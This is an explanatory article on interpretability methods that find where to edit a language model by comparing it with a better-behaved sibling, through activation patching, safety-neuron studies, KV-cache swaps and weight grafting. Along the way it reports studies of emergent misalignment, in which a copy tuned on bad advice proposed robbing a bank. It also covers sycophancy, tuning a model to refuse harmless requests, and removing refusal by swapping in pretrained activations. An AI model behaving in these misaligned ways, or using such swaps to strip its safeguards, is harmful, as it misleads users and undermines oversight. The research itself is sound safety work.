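# Finding Where to Edit a Language Model by Comparing It with an Aligned Sibling

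## What does it mean to use an aligned sibling to find where to edit?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what precedes it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training gradually adjusts. Developers usually pretrain a model on a broad body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it responds. This produces families of models that share an architecture and an ancestor. Two models in a family can answer most questions alike but differ in one important behaviour, such as whether they refuse to help with dangerous requests.

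Researchers use such pairs to find out which parts of a network control the behaviour. The *original model*, which they plan to edit, lacks the wanted behaviour, while the *sibling model* shows it. They compare the two on the same inputs and look for a small set of *components* (parts of the network that they can change separately) that accounts for the difference. This search is called *localisation*. They then change those components in the original model and leave the rest unchanged.

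### A model tuned to give bad medical advice

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is a freely available chat model with about 14 billion weights. One variant was further fine-tuned on wrong answers to medical questions, which damaged its behavior well beyond medicine. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) asked this variant broad, open-ended questions, and a second language model acting as judge rated 35.6% of its answers misaligned. The clean model, before that fine-tuning, scored 81.9 out of 100 on medical questions. Here the variant is the original model and the clean model is its sibling, although the clean model is also the variant's parent.

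The spread from bad advice to general misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment, and it also occurs in models other than Qwen. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 user questions in each of several domains, including health, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after tuning on the wrong answers but not after tuning on the correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy tuned on bad car-maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the openly available medical data also came in pairs of correct and incorrect advice. With such pairs, researchers can tune another copy on the correct answers to see what training on medical text does by itself.

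Other pairs fit the same scheme. The original can be a pretrained model and the sibling its instruction-tuned or chat version, as in *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies how models come to follow instructions. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair from one stage later in training. The original had learned from example conversations, and the sibling had then also learned from human preferences about harmless answers. The wanted behaviour need not concern safety. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-7B with versions tuned on arithmetic, which were better at tracking which object was in which box (82% correct against 66%).

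### The parts of the network

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in one version of Llama. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, a vector, and a stack of layers refines it. The running vector at a token's position is the *residual stream*. Each layer adds to it twice (leaving out a rescaling step):

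z′ = z + Attention(z), and then z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel through which the layers communicate, which does no processing of its own. The attention step consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel. Each head reads information from the residual stream at the current token and earlier ones, and adds it to the stream at the current token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It contains thousands of *neurons*, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how active it is. Because these contributions add up, a researcher can swap the output of one head or neuron and leave the others in the same layer untouched. There are many candidates to swap, since the 20,000 neurons that Chen and colleagues singled out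 in Llama-2-7B were only 5.7% of the total.

Fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer resources because it freezes the weights and trains only a small addition to selected matrices. The model uses W + s·BA in place of a matrix W, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and s is a scaling factor. The width of B is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 update takes 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. *An Emergent Mirage* describes two set-ups for producing misaligned models, one with a single rank-1 adapter and one with rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices. Even in the first, where the *weight difference* (the sibling's weights minus the original's) is in one known place, we still have to search for where to edit, because every later layer receives altered input and any of them may turn the small change into bad advice.

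Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on these pairs, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works without a reward model. It adjusts the language model's weights so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. Chen and colleagues used DPO to make their aligned sibling.

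### Activation patching within one model

Activation patching, the main tool for comparing the two models, began as a way to study a single model. An *activation* is the value of some part of the network on a given input, and *activation patching* means overwriting an activation in one run with the value from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved value and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles the landmark's identity. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, copying the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a sentence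 about the Eiffel Tower is enough to make the model place the Colosseum in Paris.

The map depends on the choice of prompts, because it leaves out whatever the two prompts share. If the first prompt had been the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the same steps would have located where the model handles language.

The direction of copying also matters, because a researcher who copies in only one direction can miss important components. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show that the two tests can disagree. If component C responds only when A and B are both intact, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but damaging either A or B breaks it. If C needs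 only one of the two, restoring either restores the behaviour, but damaging just one has no visible effect because the other is enough.

*Cross-model activation patching*, which Prakash and colleagues introduced, keeps the prompt fixed and takes the saved activations from the other model.

### From a comparison to an edit

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a behaviour score, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.
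2. Run both models on inputs that bring out the difference and record their activations, or subtract one set of weights from the other.
3. Rank the components, for instance by copying each one's activations or weights from the sibling into the original and noting how far the score moves.
4. Edit the original at the components that rank highest.
5. Test the edited model on fresh inputs, including inputs on which nothing should have changed.

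Two quantities summarise the outcome, and Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, gives both a precise form. *Recovery* is the share of the gap between the models that an intervention closes:

recovery = (score after the intervention − original's score) / (sibling's score − original's score)

If the original model refuses 10 of 100 harmful requests, the sibling 90 and the edited model 70, recovery is 60/80, or 75%. *Interference* is the average size of the change in score on other kinds of input. Improvements count as well as losses, because a specific edit should cause neither.

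Much depends on the first step. Asiaee fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small research model, on multiple-choice questions and scored it by the probability it gave to the correct answer followed by the end-of-text marker. The score rose steeply, but accuracy stayed at the level of guessing, and 89% of the rise came from the marker. Components that rank high on this score mainly explain how the model learned to end its text.

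### Three claims that need separate evidence

A successful comparison can suggest that a component carries the difference between the two models. Even if the component does, editing it may not reproduce the difference, and an edit that reproduces the difference may also change other things.

Even the first takes more than one experiment. Sharma and Trivedi replaced a tuned model's whole residual stream at one layer with that of its precursor and often saw the old behaviour return. They point out that the tuning may have made its change in the layers before the swap, or the later layers may be unable to overcome the state they receive. Showing that the change is in the earlier layers also requires copying the tuned model's state into the precursor and checking that the new behaviour appears. For some behaviours, installing the behaviour this way took many more layers than removing it.

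There is a practical gap between the first claim and the second, because patching supplies the sibling's activations ready-made, whereas an edited model must produce them from its own weights. Asiaee tested this in Pythia-410M. Patching five of its 408 heads and MLP blocks was enough to recover more than 90% of the gain on two of three test sets. He then trained LoRA adapters of equal size, some in layers chosen by their patching scores and some in layers picked at random. On those two test sets, the adapters in the chosen layers did better, but by less than the variation between training runs. On the third, a set of mathematics problems, they did worse than the adapters in random layers. The test was not ideal, because he chose layers by the scores of their attention heads although MLP blocks were among the highest-ranking components. Still, the results don't support the assumption that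 the best place to patch is the best place to train.

By construction, recovery provides no evidence about the third claim. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for helpfulness, and that the two behaviours need different activations from the shared neurons. Giving these neurons the activations that helpfulness training produces made the model less safe, and giving them those from safety training made it less helpful. An edit can therefore target the right components and still damage something else that depends on them.

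### In what sense the sibling is an oracle

The aligned sibling is close to an oracle for internal states. In computer science, an oracle is a device that returns the right answer to any query of a certain kind. A researcher can run the sibling on any prompt and read off the wanted internal state at every layer and position. Patching within one model can't provide these states for sound advice or refusal because, as Chen and colleagues argue, no change of prompt captures what alignment training did.

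The activations taken from the sibling need to come from the same prompt. Sharma and Trivedi could remove refusal from the chat version of Llama-2-7B by swapping in the pretrained model's activations on the same request. Activations from unrelated text, or an average over many prompts, turned almost all the output into gibberish. The pretrained model's activations are usable because the two models share ancestry, but the swap can still disrupt the output. Five of the six pairs of pretrained and aligned models still wrote mostly coherent text after the swap, while in the Llama-2-7B pair about half the responses broke down.

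Comparing a model with its sibling does not show which of their differences matter. Tuning shifts activations all over the network, and much of the shift may have to do with tone, format or length. Sun and colleagues say they do not assume that their two models differ only in the ability under study. Researchers who break activations down into interpretable features have the same problem. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) warns that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features unique to one model, of which perhaps a small fraction bear on risk. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* goes further and reports that earlier comparisons of a fine-tuned model with its base fail to isolate the unusual behaviours that auditors look for. The behaviour score is therefore needed to identify the differences that matter. The sibling's state is not always correct either,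 and a clean model that scores 81.9 on medical questions passes on its own mistakes.

### Why not simply deploy the sibling?

The usual reason to edit a model instead of switching to its well-behaved sibling is that the original can do things the sibling cannot. If a company tunes a model on its own work and then discovers a harmful side effect, going back to the parent model would remove the side effect but also lose the gains from tuning. The arithmetic-tuned versions of Llama-7B show that such gains can be real and extend beyond the training task.

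Some encouraging evidence suggests that an edit might remove the fault and keep the skill. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had the untuned model process the prompt and the tuned model write the answer. This removed most of the misalignment from bad medical advice and harmed skills such as phonetic transcription much less. But each of their tuned models had learned only one thing, so the method still needs to be tested on a model that has both a valued skill and a fault.

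Knowing the location has uses besides editing. Anthropic compares the auditor of a new model to a programmer who reviews the 50 lines of code that changed rather than the million that didn't. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of their safety neurons, and it could predict whether an answer would be harmful before the model wrote any of it.

The objection holds, however, whenever the original has nothing worth keeping, as in many of the published experiments. The bad medical adviser was made for research, and its last round of tuning taught it wrong answers. Someone who wants a chat assistant should likewise use the chat model rather than edit its pretrained ancestor. The objection also has force when the repair needs the sibling at run time. Sharma and Trivedi suppress the medical model's misalignment with clean activations, but they leave open whether such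 a hybrid is fit to deploy. An alternative to both options needs little data. Wang and colleagues tuned a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code on 200 benign examples, which fully suppressed the misalignment.

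## How does copying activations between the two models locate a behaviour?

In cross-model activation patching, a researcher might copy the activation of neuron 700 in the sibling into neuron 700 of the original. This helps locate a behaviour only if the two neurons do the same job, a condition that patching within one model meets automatically. If they do different jobs, the copied number is noise to the later layers, and a change in the output is not evidence of where the behaviour arises.

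### Why the models need a common ancestor

Two networks that started from different random weights fail this condition, even if they share an architecture and training data, because the numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping neurons 7 and 12, along with the weights into and out of them, doesn't change what the network computes. Training doesn't tie a particular function to a particular number, so neuron 7 in one network has no special relation to neuron 7 in another. The same is true of the attention heads in a layer. Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, whose neurons already have functions, and usually changes the weights only slightly, so neuron 7 in the sibling still corresponds to neuron 7 in the original.

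Shared ancestry makes it likely that the jobs match but doesn't guarantee it, because enough further training could give a neuron a new job. Some tuning methods reduce this risk. Written as a formula, the output of an MLP is

MLP(x) = a₁(x)·v₁ + a₂(x)·v₂ + …

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ its fixed vector. A tuning method called (IA)³ multiplies each activation by a learned factor and leaves the existing weights frozen. Neuron i still responds to the same pattern and still adds vᵢ, only more or less strongly. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³ on the MLPs for this reason, and it trained only 0.005% as many numbers as full fine-tuning would have.

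LoRA does less to keep components comparable between the two models, because it changes the weight matrices themselves, and therefore the vectors vᵢ, though only by a low-rank addition. Full fine-tuning does not restrict changes to low rank, and Chen and colleagues say they do not know how it would affect their results. The best evidence that components can stay comparable even after full fine-tuning comes from the experiment that introduced cross-model patching.

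### Patching a single predicted word

Prakash and colleagues wanted to explain why training Llama-7B on arithmetic had made it better at keeping track of objects in boxes. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F") and ended with a phrase such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The researchers studied Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which both improved, were trained on the same arithmetic data, Goat with LoRA and FLoat by updating all the weights. Vicuna-7B was trained on user conversations and scored only one percentage point above Llama-7B.

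Prakash and colleagues first traced Llama-7B's computation for the task to 72 attention heads in four groups. Some heads detect the right object's position in the list, others pass this position to the last token, and a final group, the Value Fetchers, uses it to look up the object and copy its name. To test whether the tuned models do the task in the same way, the researchers held all other heads at their average output. Llama then scored 66%, as high as the whole model did. Goat scored 73% and FLoat 72%, compared with 82% for each whole model. Random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero. Further patching within each model indicated that the groups also kept their roles. These results are direct evidence that the components were comparable, even in the fully tuned FLoat.

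Prakash and colleagues then ran Llama and a tuned model on the same prompt and copied the tuned model's outputs into Llama, one group of heads at a time. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama's performance to the tuned model's level, and copying those of the heads that transmit the position also produced a large gain. They found it noteworthy that the copied activations worked at all, since tuning could have changed the information into a form that Llama's later layers could not use.

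The experiment shows that the gain passes through the Value Fetchers, but not that tuning changed them. They come last in the chain, so their output includes any improvement made earlier. The arithmetic-tuned models also used more heads for the task, about 175, and Prakash and colleagues suspect that the additional heads contribute to the better output.

### Patching a whole answer

Harmlessness is harder to study this way because it has no single correct next word and must be judged from the whole answer. Once the two models choose different words, they are also processing different texts. Chen and colleagues dealt with this in two stages.

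The first stage ranks the neurons. The original model answers 200 prompts from conversations in which people try to elicit harmful replies. Both models then process the same text, consisting of each prompt and the original's answer, and the researchers record every MLP neuron at every token of the answer. The *change score* of neuron i is the root mean square of the difference:

cᵢ = √( (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ in the original − aᵢ in the sibling)² )

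The sum runs over all N answer tokens, about 40,000 in the experiments. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences. A neuron that differs by 0.03 at every token scores 0.03, while one that differs by 0.3 at every tenth token and not at all elsewhere scores 0.095, although both have the same average difference. Squaring therefore suits neurons that respond only to particular content.

The second stage tests the neurons at the top of the ranking by patching them while the model writes:

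1. The sibling processes the text so far, and the researchers save the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. The original processes the same text with those activations in place of its own.
3. The original's next token joins the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

Both models therefore always have the same text in front of them, including whatever the patched model has just written.

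To measure safety, Chen and colleagues used a separate model that gives each answer a cost, with lower numbers for safer answers. Safety improved gradually as they patched more neurons. With the top 20,000, they report, the original recovered over 90% of the sibling's safety. That figure compares the two costs directly, so it depends on where the cost scale has its zero. The share of the gap closed, computed from their published scores, is a better measure:

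| Model | Share of neurons patched | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.7% | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 2.9% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The four test sets contain harmful requests, and the last consists of prompts that people wrote to get around safety training. The neurons were ranked using prompts from other data, so they evidently matter beyond the data that identified them. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the version of the work published in 2025, reports over 90% recovery on several such test sets, but most of the earlier scores are lower than that when measured as a share of the gap. Recovery is lower still when the patched model is the pretrained one, which is two rounds of tuning away from the sibling. In that case, the same method closes about two thirds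 of the gap on BeaverTails.

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles stayed at 5.4 in the tuned Llama-2 and rose by 0.1 in the other two models. This rules out general damage to the models' command of language, but it is a narrow test for side effects, especially since many of the same neurons also matter for helpfulness.

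The ranking was stable. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the resulting sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. The neurons' function is less clear. The researchers looked up which words the top neurons' vectors vᵢ make more likely, and found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets but nothing about safety.

### How much a random control can rule out

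To test whether the effect of patching 20,000 safety neurons depended on which neurons were chosen, Chen and colleagues also patched random neurons, taking the same number from each layer. Layers differ in their influence on the output, so without this matching, a difference in the results could have come from the choice of layers rather than the choice of neurons. Patching the random neurons had no effect on safety. When they instead patched blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, the effect shrank quickly.

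These controls show that the set as a whole matters, but not which neurons in it do. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, tests candidates one at a time. Working within a single model, it replaces a neuron's activation with that neuron's average on harmless queries and measures how much less likely the model becomes to begin with a refusal. It does the same to 300 control neurons, spread across the layers in the same way, to estimate how large an effect arises by chance. A candidate counts only if its effect exceeds that level after a correction for the number of tests. The study then repeats the search to find backup neurons, which take over when the first ones are disabled. However, testing neurons one at a time can miss those that work only in combination.

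Researchers also disagree about how many neurons safety depends on. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, put safety neurons at less than 1% of the total, counting those that are consistently crucial when a model handles harmful queries. Chen and colleagues instead look for a set of neurons whose activations are enough to make another model safe. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025) finds that DPO lowers toxicity through shifts spread across all MLP neurons.

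These findings are compatible, because a small set of neurons can restore most of a behaviour even if training changed every neuron a little. The gradual improvement that Chen and colleagues saw fits this explanation. They chose 20,000 neurons as a point on a rising curve, so the figure is not a measurement of a safety module's size.

### Recovery, interference and the ceiling

The experiments so far use different scores and different components, but the definitions of recovery and interference from Asiaee apply to all of them. In symbols, let f₀ be the original model, f₁ the sibling and ψ the behaviour score. For a set S of components, P_S is the original model with the activations in S replaced by the sibling's on the same input. Recovery is then Rec(S)/G, where both terms are averages over inputs that bring out the behaviour:

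G = average of [ψ(f₁) − ψ(f₀)]

Rec(S) = average of [ψ(P_S) − ψ(f₀)]

The ratio has no meaning when G is close to zero, which is why Vicuna could not have helped Prakash and colleagues to explain a gain on the box task. Interference uses the same difference on other kinds of input, but without its sign:

Int(S) = average of |ψ(P_S) − ψ(f₀)|

Interference averages the absolute changes across inputs, so a rise of 5 on one input and a fall of 5 on another give an interference of 5 instead of cancelling out. In Asiaee's account, the ideal set has the highest recovery after separate penalties for interference and size.

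Before looking for a small set of components, a researcher can patch every candidate at once. Asiaee calls the share this recovers the *patching ceiling*. A value well below 100% suggests that tuning changed something outside the candidates, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors. A smaller set can exceed the ceiling if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour.

If tuning changed the computations of only a few components, patching all of them must make the original model match the sibling on every input. Each unchanged component then receives the same inputs as in the sibling, so it computes the same outputs, from the first layer to the last. The experiments with (IA)³ come close to this case. Tuning changed only the factors on the MLP neurons, so copying all the neurons, including their factors, would turn the original into the sibling. The only open question is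 how few neurons are enough.

The exact case also sets a limit on what patching can achieve. If the patched model equals the sibling everywhere, it has all the side effects that the sibling's training caused on other inputs. This interference remains however precisely the researcher has located the changed components.

### Why the scores of single components do not add up

Most fine-tuning changes every weight, so a small set recovers the behaviour only approximately. For this case Asiaee writes the gain on a given input as a sum over the patched components plus a remainder:

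ψ(P_S) − ψ(f₀) = Σ gₘ·Δₘ + R

Here Δₘ is the change in the activation of component m, and gₘ is the slope of the score with respect to that activation, with the other patched activations held fixed. The remainder R is at most half the score's greatest curvature times the squared size of the whole change. A component therefore contributes when its activation changed and the score is sensitive to that activation. Chen and colleagues' change score measures only the change, so they needed patching to confirm the ranking.

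The slope of a component depends on what else is in the set. Take three components in a chain, u → v → z, where v copies u, z copies v, and z is the behaviour score. All three equal 1 in the original model. Tuning raised u to 3 in the sibling, so v and z also equal 3 there, and the gap in the behaviour score is 2. Patching u alone into the original raises v and z to 3, a gain of 2. Patching v alone also raises z to 3, so the two separate gains add up to 4, twice the gap. Patching both still gives a gain of 2, because the patch on v overwrites the value v copied from u.

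In this example, u and v tie for first place, although tuning changed only u. Copying the activations of both gives no more recovery than copying those of one, and editing the weights of v may mean editing a component that only passes the change on. The Value Fetchers in Llama could, like v, be passing on a change made elsewhere.

Scoring components one at a time can also miss an effect altogether. Suppose the score is u × v, where u and v are the values of two components that don't depend on each other, and both are 0 in the original and 1 in the sibling. Patching either one alone leaves the score at 0, but patching both raises it to 1. The slopes are zero at the starting point, so the entire gain is in the remainder R. For these reasons, Asiaee uses single-component scores only to rank candidates, then patches the top-ranked ones together to see how much they recover.

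### Tests on networks with a known answer

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which components a method ought to find, so Asiaee built small networks in which he determined the correct components himself. One was a transformer with 16 attention heads, trained to read a label from three positions in a sequence of 32 tokens. He then moved the label to three other positions and retrained only three of the heads. A perfect method would pick exactly those three, giving an overlap of 1 between the heads it picked and the heads he retrained.

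Ranking heads by how much their activations had changed gave a perfect overlap, even after he added random noise to the other heads. Greedy patching, which at each step adds the head that raises recovery most, reached an overlap of 0.90. He then added three decoys, which were copies of the retrained heads with their outputs shrunk to a twentieth. The decoys' activations changed as much as those of the real heads but had little effect. The ranking's overlap fell to 0.48, while that of greedy patching fell only to 0.80.

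Asiaee designed the decoys to mislead that ranking, so the test shows how the ranking can fail but not how often. A neuron whose activation changes a lot but whose vector vᵢ is short would be such a decoy. The test is also less favourable to the method he later used in language models, which patches each component once, by itself. That method reached 0.64 with decoys present, but the uncertainty over five runs was too large to distinguish this from 0.48.

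### Five components out of 408

For the language-model experiments, Asiaee fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M on 1,024 examples at a time from three sources. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. He also tuned the larger Pythia-1.4B on PubMedQA. The candidates in each model were 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. The score was the log-probability of the reference answer, including the marker that ends the text, which accounts for much of the gain on the two sets with short answers. The table gives the share of that gain recovered on test questions:

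| Model and data | Ranking by | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, GSM8K | patching | 22% | 34% | 69% |
| Pythia-410M, MMLU | patching | 74% | 93% | 98% |
| Pythia-410M, PubMedQA | patching | 92% | 103% | 102% |
| Pythia-1.4B, PubMedQA | patching | 76% | 94% | 107% |
| Pythia-1.4B, PubMedQA | activation change | −80% | −71% | −16% |
| Pythia-1.4B, PubMedQA | random order | 4% | 4% | 44% |

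The ceiling was between 99% and 102% in every case, so the candidates cover nearly everything that mattered. How concentrated the gain is depends on the task. Five components recover nearly all of it on MMLU and PubMedQA, where the reference answer is one token plus the end marker, but only a third on GSM8K, where the worked solutions average 98 tokens. Replies in harmless conversation are closer in length to worked solutions than to one-word answers, so the MMLU figures are a poor guide to how many components a safety edit would need.

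The negative numbers are the strongest evidence against ranking components by activation change. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, copying activations for the three components with the largest changes moved the model away from the sibling by 80% of the gap, and copying them for random components did better. In the smaller model, this ranking was also worse than chance on GSM8K, but it did reasonably well on the other two sets.

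Some components help only when others change with them. In Pythia-410M on GSM8K, patching all the attention heads alone recovered 74% of the gain, while patching all the MLP blocks alone made the score much worse than the original's (−161%). Patching both recovered 100%. The sibling's MLP blocks apparently depend on attention outputs that the original does not produce.

The top five of the 408 components on PubMedQA were all MLP blocks, in both models. An MLP block in Pythia-410M has 32 times as many weights as an attention head, so these five hold about 14% of the weights in the model's layers, though they make up only about 1% of the components. Patching whole blocks narrows the search considerably, but someone who wants to change only a few neurons would have to keep searching inside them.

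The choice of top components was only partly stable. Asiaee scored the larger model's components separately on two halves of his data, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Between models tuned with different random seeds and scored on different samples, the correlation was 0.96 on GSM8K but 0.62 on PubMedQA and 0.44 on MMLU. The top eight components on MMLU had little in common from one seed to the next. Safety neurons, by contrast, overlapped by more than 95%, perhaps because (IA)³ leaves training much less freedom than full fine-tuning does. A map of one sibling may therefore partly reflect chance in a single training run.

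Ranking the components this way is cheap. For Pythia-1.4B it took 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

### Which tokens carry the difference

Copying activations can also show where in the text a behaviour arises. A tuned model might process the prompt differently from its untuned parent, or it might process the prompt similarly and differ only in how it writes the answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Loos and Eberle swapped the two models' memory of earlier tokens.

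This memory is the *KV cache*. At every token, an attention head computes query, key and value vectors. The match between the current token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value flows into the current position. The model stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through these keys and values. If one model processes the prompt and the other writes the answer from the resulting cache, any tuned behaviour that appears must have come either through the cache or from the writing model's weights.

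Loos and Eberle tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks, with a LoRA adapter for each. Four tasks taught conventions, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests. Four taught dispositions, including sycophancy (endorsing users' false claims about geography) and the misalignment that follows from bad medical advice. Four taught capabilities, such as extracting data into a fixed format or transcribing Georgian words phonetically. Loos and Eberle copied the cache in both directions, for the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer as the model generated it.

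Conventions mostly transferred with the cache. For instance, an untuned model that wrote from a tuned model's cache usually answered in German, although it wrote without capital letters in only about 48% of answers on Qwen2.5. Dispositions transferred substantially. On Qwen2.5, 7.2% of the medically mistrained model's answers were misaligned, and none of the untuned model's were. When the untuned model used the mistrained model's cache for both prompt and answer, 4.8% of its answers were misaligned, about two thirds of the mistrained model's rate. Capabilities mostly did not transfer, except for some of the phonetic transcription.

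The reverse exchange shows whether a tuned model needs its own cache to keep the behaviour. Together the two directions sort the tasks as follows:

| | Tuned model needs its own cache | Tuned model does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuned cache is enough for the untuned model** | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning on the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
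| **Tuned cache is not enough** | Misalignment on Qwen, if the last prompt token is left out | Data extraction, sentence parsing, phonetic transcription |

One explanation is that tuning for conventions and dispositions works like an instruction written into the representation of the prompt, which triggers an ability the untuned model already has, whereas a new skill needs the tuned weights while the model generates its response. This limit on transferring skills seems to come from ordinary fine-tuning rather than from the cache itself, because Loos and Eberle cite studies in which caches trained for the purpose carried reasoning skills into an unchanged model.

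The cell for misalignment on Qwen shows how much can depend on one token. To find such positions, Loos and Eberle extended the exchanged cache one token at a time and measured how the writing model's predictions shifted:

s = D_untuned / (D_untuned + D_tuned)

Each D is the divergence between the patched model's next-token probabilities and those of one of the two models. The measure is 0 when the patched model's predictions equal the untuned model's and 1 when they equal the tuned model's. If the divergence is 0.3 from the untuned model and 0.1 from the tuned one, the measure is 0.75. It cannot replace counts of actual behaviour, because it can also change when the predictions move away from both models.

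The shift came in jumps. On Qwen2.5, several occurred at tokens of the fixed system prompt and of the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The user's own words mostly made little difference, but the last token before the answer had a large effect on dispositions. The system prompt and template tokens were the same in every training example, so tuning could attach a change to them that affects whatever follows. Exchanging the cache changes the keys and values of all layers at once, so it identifies the positions that carry a behaviour but not the components that put it there. It therefore complements the maps of heads and neurons.

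The result depends on how heavily the model was tuned. With the learning rate used for the main experiments, a Qwen2.5 model tuned to answer in German stopped doing so when it wrote from the untuned model's cache. At ten times that rate, it still answered in German 64% of the time, and at twenty times, 86%. Full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at about eight times the learning rate. In more heavily tuned models, the behaviour is therefore also in the weights that write the answer, so swapping the cache no longer fully removes it.

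Even where the swap works, it is not specific to the unwanted behaviour. Loos and Eberle cite an experiment in which other researchers restored alignment in misaligned models by giving them the untuned model's cache for everything before the user's question. The same swap made a model trained to answer tersely write long answers again.

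## What does copying weights show that copying activations does not?

Copying weights shows which component's own weights produce a difference in behaviour, which anyone editing the model needs to know. Copying activations can mislead on this point. In the chain u → v → z from the previous section, copying the activation of either u or v raised the score by 2, although tuning had changed only u. Copying the sibling's weights into u raises u's activation to 3, v passes that value on, and the score rises by the full 2. Copying the sibling's weights into v leaves the score unchanged, because v has the same weights in both models and still receives a 1 from u. Here u is a *source component*, whose own weights create the difference, and v is a *routing component*, which passes on what it receives.

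Copying weights, or *weight grafting*, can still miss components that work only in combination. If tuning made one neuron write a new signal and a later neuron respond to it, grafting either one alone has no effect.

### A mask over individual weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how few of a tuned model's weights are enough to transfer its skill. Let θ₀ be the original's weights and θ₁ the sibling's. A mask γ has one entry for each weight, either 0 or 1, and the grafted model is

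θ(γ) = γ⊙θ₁ + (1 − γ)⊙θ₀ = θ₀ + γ⊙(θ₁ − θ₀)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The grafted model has the sibling's weight wherever the mask is 1 and the original's weight elsewhere. The second form shows that grafting adds selected entries of the weight difference to the original.

There are too many possible masks to try them all, so the researchers learned one by gradient descent. They started from a mask γ_base that selects the weights that had moved most in tuning, and gave every weight a trainable number S:

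γ = γ_base⊙(1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base)⊙σ(S)

The function σ maps S to values between 0 and 1, so σ(S) measures how far an entry has flipped from its starting value. It starts near 0 for every entry. About 100 training steps then adjust S to reduce the grafted model's errors on the task, while the weights stay fixed at the values of one model or the other.

The test model was RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, tuned on 13 classification tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Grafts of fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the total, kept over 95% of the tuned model's accuracy on every task in the larger of two training set-ups. In the smaller one, three tasks fell just short of 95%. These percentages are the graft's accuracy divided by the tuned model's, so they are higher than recovery. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the graft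 scored 84.7% and the tuned model 88.0%, a ratio of 96%. The graft kept 91% of the tuned model's gain over the 50% that guessing would give.

Grafting the weights that had changed most worked much worse at this size. Those weights were a useful starting mask, but the training steps had to correct it. Ranking by size of change therefore has the same weakness for weights as for activations.

Tuning also made the models overconfident, a side effect that the small graft mostly avoided. On tasks with two input sentences, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13.2 percentage points in the tuned models and 3.6 in the grafted models. Most of the weight difference had apparently added confidence but little accuracy. A graft can therefore be better than the sibling in some respects, which is impossible for a patch that reproduces the sibling exactly.

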